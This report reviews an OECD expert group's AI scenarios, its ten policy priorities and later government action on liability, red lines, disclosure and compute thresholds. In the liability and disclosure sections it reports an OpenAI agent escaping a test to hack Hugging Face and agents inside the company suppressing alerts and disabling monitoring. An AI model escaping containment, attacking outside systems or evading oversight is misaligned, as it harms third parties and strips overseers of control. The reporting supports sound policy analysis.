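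"Plausible" is too vague to help a finance ministry decide how much to spend. It could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance, and a government might reasonably prepare for superintelligence in both cases but on very different scales. Nine interviews would have been a weak basis for precise probabilities, but the paper could have included each expert's rough estimate without endorsing any of them. A member had suggested something similar in November 2024, when the group discussed how to report disagreement.

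The four scenarios also appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the successor to the assessment that Bengio had presented to the group. The OECD worked with the report's writers to include them. This brought the scenarios to people who might not otherwise read an OECD working paper, but it isn't independent confirmation, because members of the safety report's writing team had given the OECD comments and suggestions, and Bengio was one of the nine experts interviewed.

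### What would separate the scenarios

The scenarios are hard to tell apart in their early years. In the "continues" scenario, the length of software tasks that agents can complete grows from 2 hours in October 2025 to about 8 hours by December 2026. It reaches 5 to 7 hours in the slower scenario and 9 or 10 in the faster one. A different selection of test tasks could easily produce gaps of that size. Only the stall scenario is clearly different, because its limit is 4 hours. An agent that completes half of the day-long programming tasks it attempts has passed that limit and is at least keeping up with the old trend.

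Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a faster fall in it would count against the idea that larger models are bringing weaker returns. But Hobbs and colleagues warned that models might keep getting better at predicting text without gaining abilities of much economic value. The most direct evidence for the accelerating scenario would be how much AI shortens the research that goes into the next model.

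None of this would settle the argument about control, and evidence that could is more likely to come from incidents. If AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another organisation's computers, it would show that their developer had failed to contain them and that systems short of AGI could do serious harm against their operators' wishes. Members who wanted more attention to narrower systems and those who wanted more work on alignment would both have a strong case. If staff could then find the agents, shut them down and repair the damage, the loss of control would have been temporary rather than lasting. One such incident would be little evidence of how often future systems could prevent people from regaining control.

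## The ten policy priorities and what governments have done since

The ten policy priorities in the 2024 report are broad enough that each probably includes several of the 66 options on the expert group's longer list. The descriptions in the OECD's article on the report make most of the links between policies and risks clear, although the OECD doesn't match them one by one.

| Priority | What the OECD wants | Risks it would mainly reduce |
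|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear rules, especially on liability | Settle who is responsible when AI causes harm | Accidents in critical systems, lack of accountability |
| 2. Red lines | Ban uses that severely infringe human rights or invite misuse | Surveillance, manipulation, cyberattacks |
| 3. Disclosure | Make developers reveal how they built and tested their models | Opacity, governments falling behind |
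| 4. Risk management | Assess harms before deployment and monitor systems afterwards | Accidents, misaligned objectives |
| 5. Less racing | Agree on global safety standards | Competitive races |
| 6. Safety research | Fund work on alignment, interpretability and testing | Misaligned objectives, opacity |
| 7. Workforce preparation | Retrain workers and plan for large falls in wages or employment | Inequality |
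| 8. A stronger civil society | Involve outside groups in policy and help them use AI | Concentrated power, lack of accountability |
| 9. Limits on concentrated power | Protect competition and support publicly available technology | Concentrated power, inequality |
| 10. Policies for specific benefits | Encourage AI for healthcare or the climate, for example | None directly |

The ten priorities are weakest on cyberattacks and disinformation, the first two risks on the OECD's list. Both usually involve people who intend harm, and a government ban alone won't stop criminals. Rules for developers could make misuse harder, but none of the priorities is mainly about defending power grids or elections.

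The list also covers the concerns of both the members who put broad governance first and those who put technical safety first. It includes civil society and competition as well as safety research.

According to the abstract, the report reviews existing policies and remaining gaps. Rossi had told members that this gap analysis would identify where governments had begun to act. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation for lawyers, summarises the report as saying that there has been progress but more concrete action is needed. To address one of the gaps, the OECD's article calls for more investment in governments' capacity for foresight.

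Governments have since acted on several of the priorities, but similar proposals were already common, and there is no sign that the report prompted any of the measures below.

### Liability and the California lawsuit

A company that has to pay for the damage its AI causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator understands the technology as well as the company does. But liability can be difficult to prove. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes liability law as designed for stable technologies, causes that a court can trace and identifiable human decisions. A misdiagnosed patient may never find out whether the model, the hospital's settings or the doctor was at fault, and the companies involved will hold most of the evidence.

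California is now testing how far existing law applies to AI companies. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's AI agent escaped from an isolated test and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta considers OpenAI a "public nuisance", the legal term for something that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of breaking a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices.

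OpenAI itself announced that its agent had broken in, which removes part of the usual problem of proof. The dispute is over whether the company behaved wrongly. Bonta alleges that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the lawsuit appears to single it out. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

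That reply could help OpenAI show that it wasn't unusually careless, but it also weakens the argument that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told his office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents. The number is hard to interpret without those details, because an incident might be anything from an agent opening a file it wasn't supposed to read to an agent attacking another company.

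Even if Bonta wins, the case may not establish the clear rule that the OECD recommended. He is applying general laws to AI after the event. Florida did much the same in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the state's suit against OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, which claims product liability and negligence, among other things. A trial court's decision would not bind other courts, and a settlement might produce no decision. A law that set out developers' responsibilities in advance would give them more certainty.

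### Red lines and what they might catch

The European Union adopted its AI Act, which bans some uses of AI outright, before the 2024 report came out. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 article on OECD.AI, lists the main bans: subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, indiscriminate biometric categorisation and some real-time biometric identification. The bans took effect in February 2025.

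At the expert group's meeting in November 2024, one member warned that red lines could also restrict useful applications. Live face recognition, for example, can be used to find a missing child or to follow a protester, so lawmakers have to ban both uses or write exceptions that the police might interpret too broadly. The member suggested that the group study how to prohibit harmful practices with fewer side effects.

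A ban on harmful uses would not have prevented the July attack, because nobody told the agent to attack Hugging Face. According to KQED, OpenAI had told its models to hack, but only within the test. The 2025 article separates banned uses from banned behaviours, which an AI system must never engage in even if a user asks. One example is helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers would have to show before release that their systems would stay within the limits. The article concedes that for many current language models, "probably they cannot."

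In September 2023 the group's members seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would be harmful. A standard of proof that no developer can yet meet would effectively ban the systems it covered, but only until companies found a way to provide the proof. A ban on superhuman AI alone would be narrower than a full ban, since people could go on using existing systems. We can't infer from the members' apparent agreement whether they would have opposed either of these measures.

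Vague wording also makes some red lines hard to apply. In March 2024 Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed that no AI should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Lawyers could argue for months about whether the July attack was serious enough. Another of their red lines forbids AI from taking actions to "unduly" increase its power, but it is unclear whether this covers an agent that obtains more computing power to finish a harmless task. Self-replication is easier to define, because investigators can check whether a system has copied itself.

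The OECD might have helped with these questions. One project proposed to the group for 2025 would have reviewed red lines in high-risk industries and identified those that were technically achievable and politically feasible. Another would have collected tools and good practices for making AI safe by design. Neither seems to have gone further within the group after members chose to work on scenarios. The 2025 article covers some of the same topics, but the OECD published it with a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own.

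### Disclosure and risk management

Disclosure and risk management depend on each other. If a developer has to publish its safety plan and test results, outsiders can check whether it is managing risks properly. But a company could publish a poor plan and follow it faithfully.

Much of the early disclosure was voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that described their safety work under a reporting framework based on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD analysed the answers and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). However, the companies were reporting on themselves, and firms with little to show could decline to take part.

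Several American states have made disclosure compulsory for large developers. The Paypers describes two of the laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but they will have 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

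A short deadline does little good if the developer doesn't know anything has happened. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion in July, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor who only read the company's safety plan could easily miss such a failure, so the value of the Illinois audits will depend on whether auditors can test the monitoring themselves.

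In September 2023 one member of the expert group named four conditions for effective regulation: technical capacity with proper budgets and authority, the legal power to impose penalties, enough international cooperation to stop activity from moving elsewhere, and political support. New York can impose penalties, but its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered by the law. A large developer might worry more about the publicity than the fine.

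The OECD has also issued due diligence guidance for companies that develop or use AI. In *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, the civil-society network OECD Watch recommends using the guidance but criticises it for not addressing governments, which also use AI and may misuse it. This is a serious omission because the policy priorities include protection from state surveillance.

### Who should be covered, and above what level

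New York uses revenue to decide which developers its law covers. Revenue is easy to check, but it doesn't measure danger. Governments have also used training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU applies extra duties above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. At the expert group's June 2024 meeting, members discussed criticism that such thresholds were arbitrary. The co-chairs and the Secretariat then opened a public consultation, and an expert survey followed.

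*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared compute thresholds with three alternatives: capability thresholds, risk thresholds and red lines. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, while a risk threshold depends on the probability and severity of harm. In the paper, a red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

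They invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
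| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts also strongly agreed that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46). This is hard to square with their doubts about measurement, because a government can hardly fine a company for exceeding a level of risk that nobody can estimate reliably. The experts seem to have recognised this, since their average was exactly 0 on whether a system that exceeds a risk threshold should face a strict rule, such as a ban on its release, compared with 1.49 on whether it should face further scrutiny before release.

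*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD.AI article about a workshop at the AI Action Summit, cites an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers relying on testing alone would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the standard. Instead, they can calculate the risk largely from the known failure rates of parts. Developers have no comparable figures for a language model, which people can use for almost anything. Some workshop participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair reason to start work on thresholds for AI, but developers would still lack the data.

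Compute is much easier to measure, which helps explain why governments chose it. But better algorithms can produce a more capable model with less compute, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Experts broadly agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20). They were less united on using it to select systems for closer examination. Respondents from companies leaned against the idea (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). Only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Its direction is still consistent with the general worry about conflicts of interest, since companies would bear the cost of the extra examination.

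The 45 people who answered the public consultation were similarly divided. Of those who discussed compute thresholds, 26 wanted to combine them with other types of threshold, three thought they were enough on their own, and four strongly opposed using them.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had never directly asked the experts whether thresholds were an appropriate tool, and that the survey may have implied that they were. Some members of the Futures group raised this more basic question when they discussed the early results in November 2024. They suggested that a threshold makes sense where risk rises sharply above a certain level, as with speed limits. Others distinguished the level of risk, which researchers can study, from the level society should accept, which is a value judgement that better measurement would not help to make.

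Respondents agreed more on extreme cases. They supported pausing development when a system crosses a red line, until it no longer crosses it (1.27). Many experts may therefore oppose a general ban but still want companies to stop under specific conditions.

### Competition and the race to release

Suppose two companies each need three more months to test a new model. If both wait, neither falls behind. If only one waits, its rival may win the customers and investors, so each has a reason to release early even if both would prefer to finish testing. A rule that binds both removes that reason. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes research that supports this argument. Bueno de Mesquita of the University of Chicago explains there that firms may sometimes favour regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

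Companies could try to reach the same result by themselves, but an agreement between rivals to delay their products may look like a cartel and can break competition law. Governments can avoid this problem by setting the standard themselves or by stating which kinds of safety cooperation they allow.

The OECD's ninth priority, preventing monopolies and ensuring fair competition, makes the choice harder because more competitors could mean a faster race. Fewer companies might find it easier to slow down, but they would have more power. The Chicago researchers also found that the effects of several proposed remedies, including limits on computing power and industry consolidation, were often complex and interconnected. To follow both OECD priorities, a government would need safety rules that applied equally to new and established firms.

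The rules also have to apply across countries, or a company that obeys them may lose to one that doesn't have to. The OECD wanted global safety standards for this reason, but JD Supra doubts whether its urging will stop countries' approaches from diverging. Rules differ even within the United States, where California and New York set different deadlines for reporting an incident.

### Who has used the report

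There is little evidence of the 2024 report's influence. The clearest official use of the group's first year of work came from within the OECD. Schönstein told members in November 2024 that their scenarios had been a key input to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on the future of global AI governance. However, the meeting used the scenarios and not the report, which had not yet come out.

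Outside the OECD, there is little public evidence that a government has based a law or budget on the report, and little detailed criticism of it. The priorities are so general that their influence would be hard to detect. A ministry that decided to fund safety research in 2025 could have taken the idea from the OECD, the international AI summits or its own scientists.
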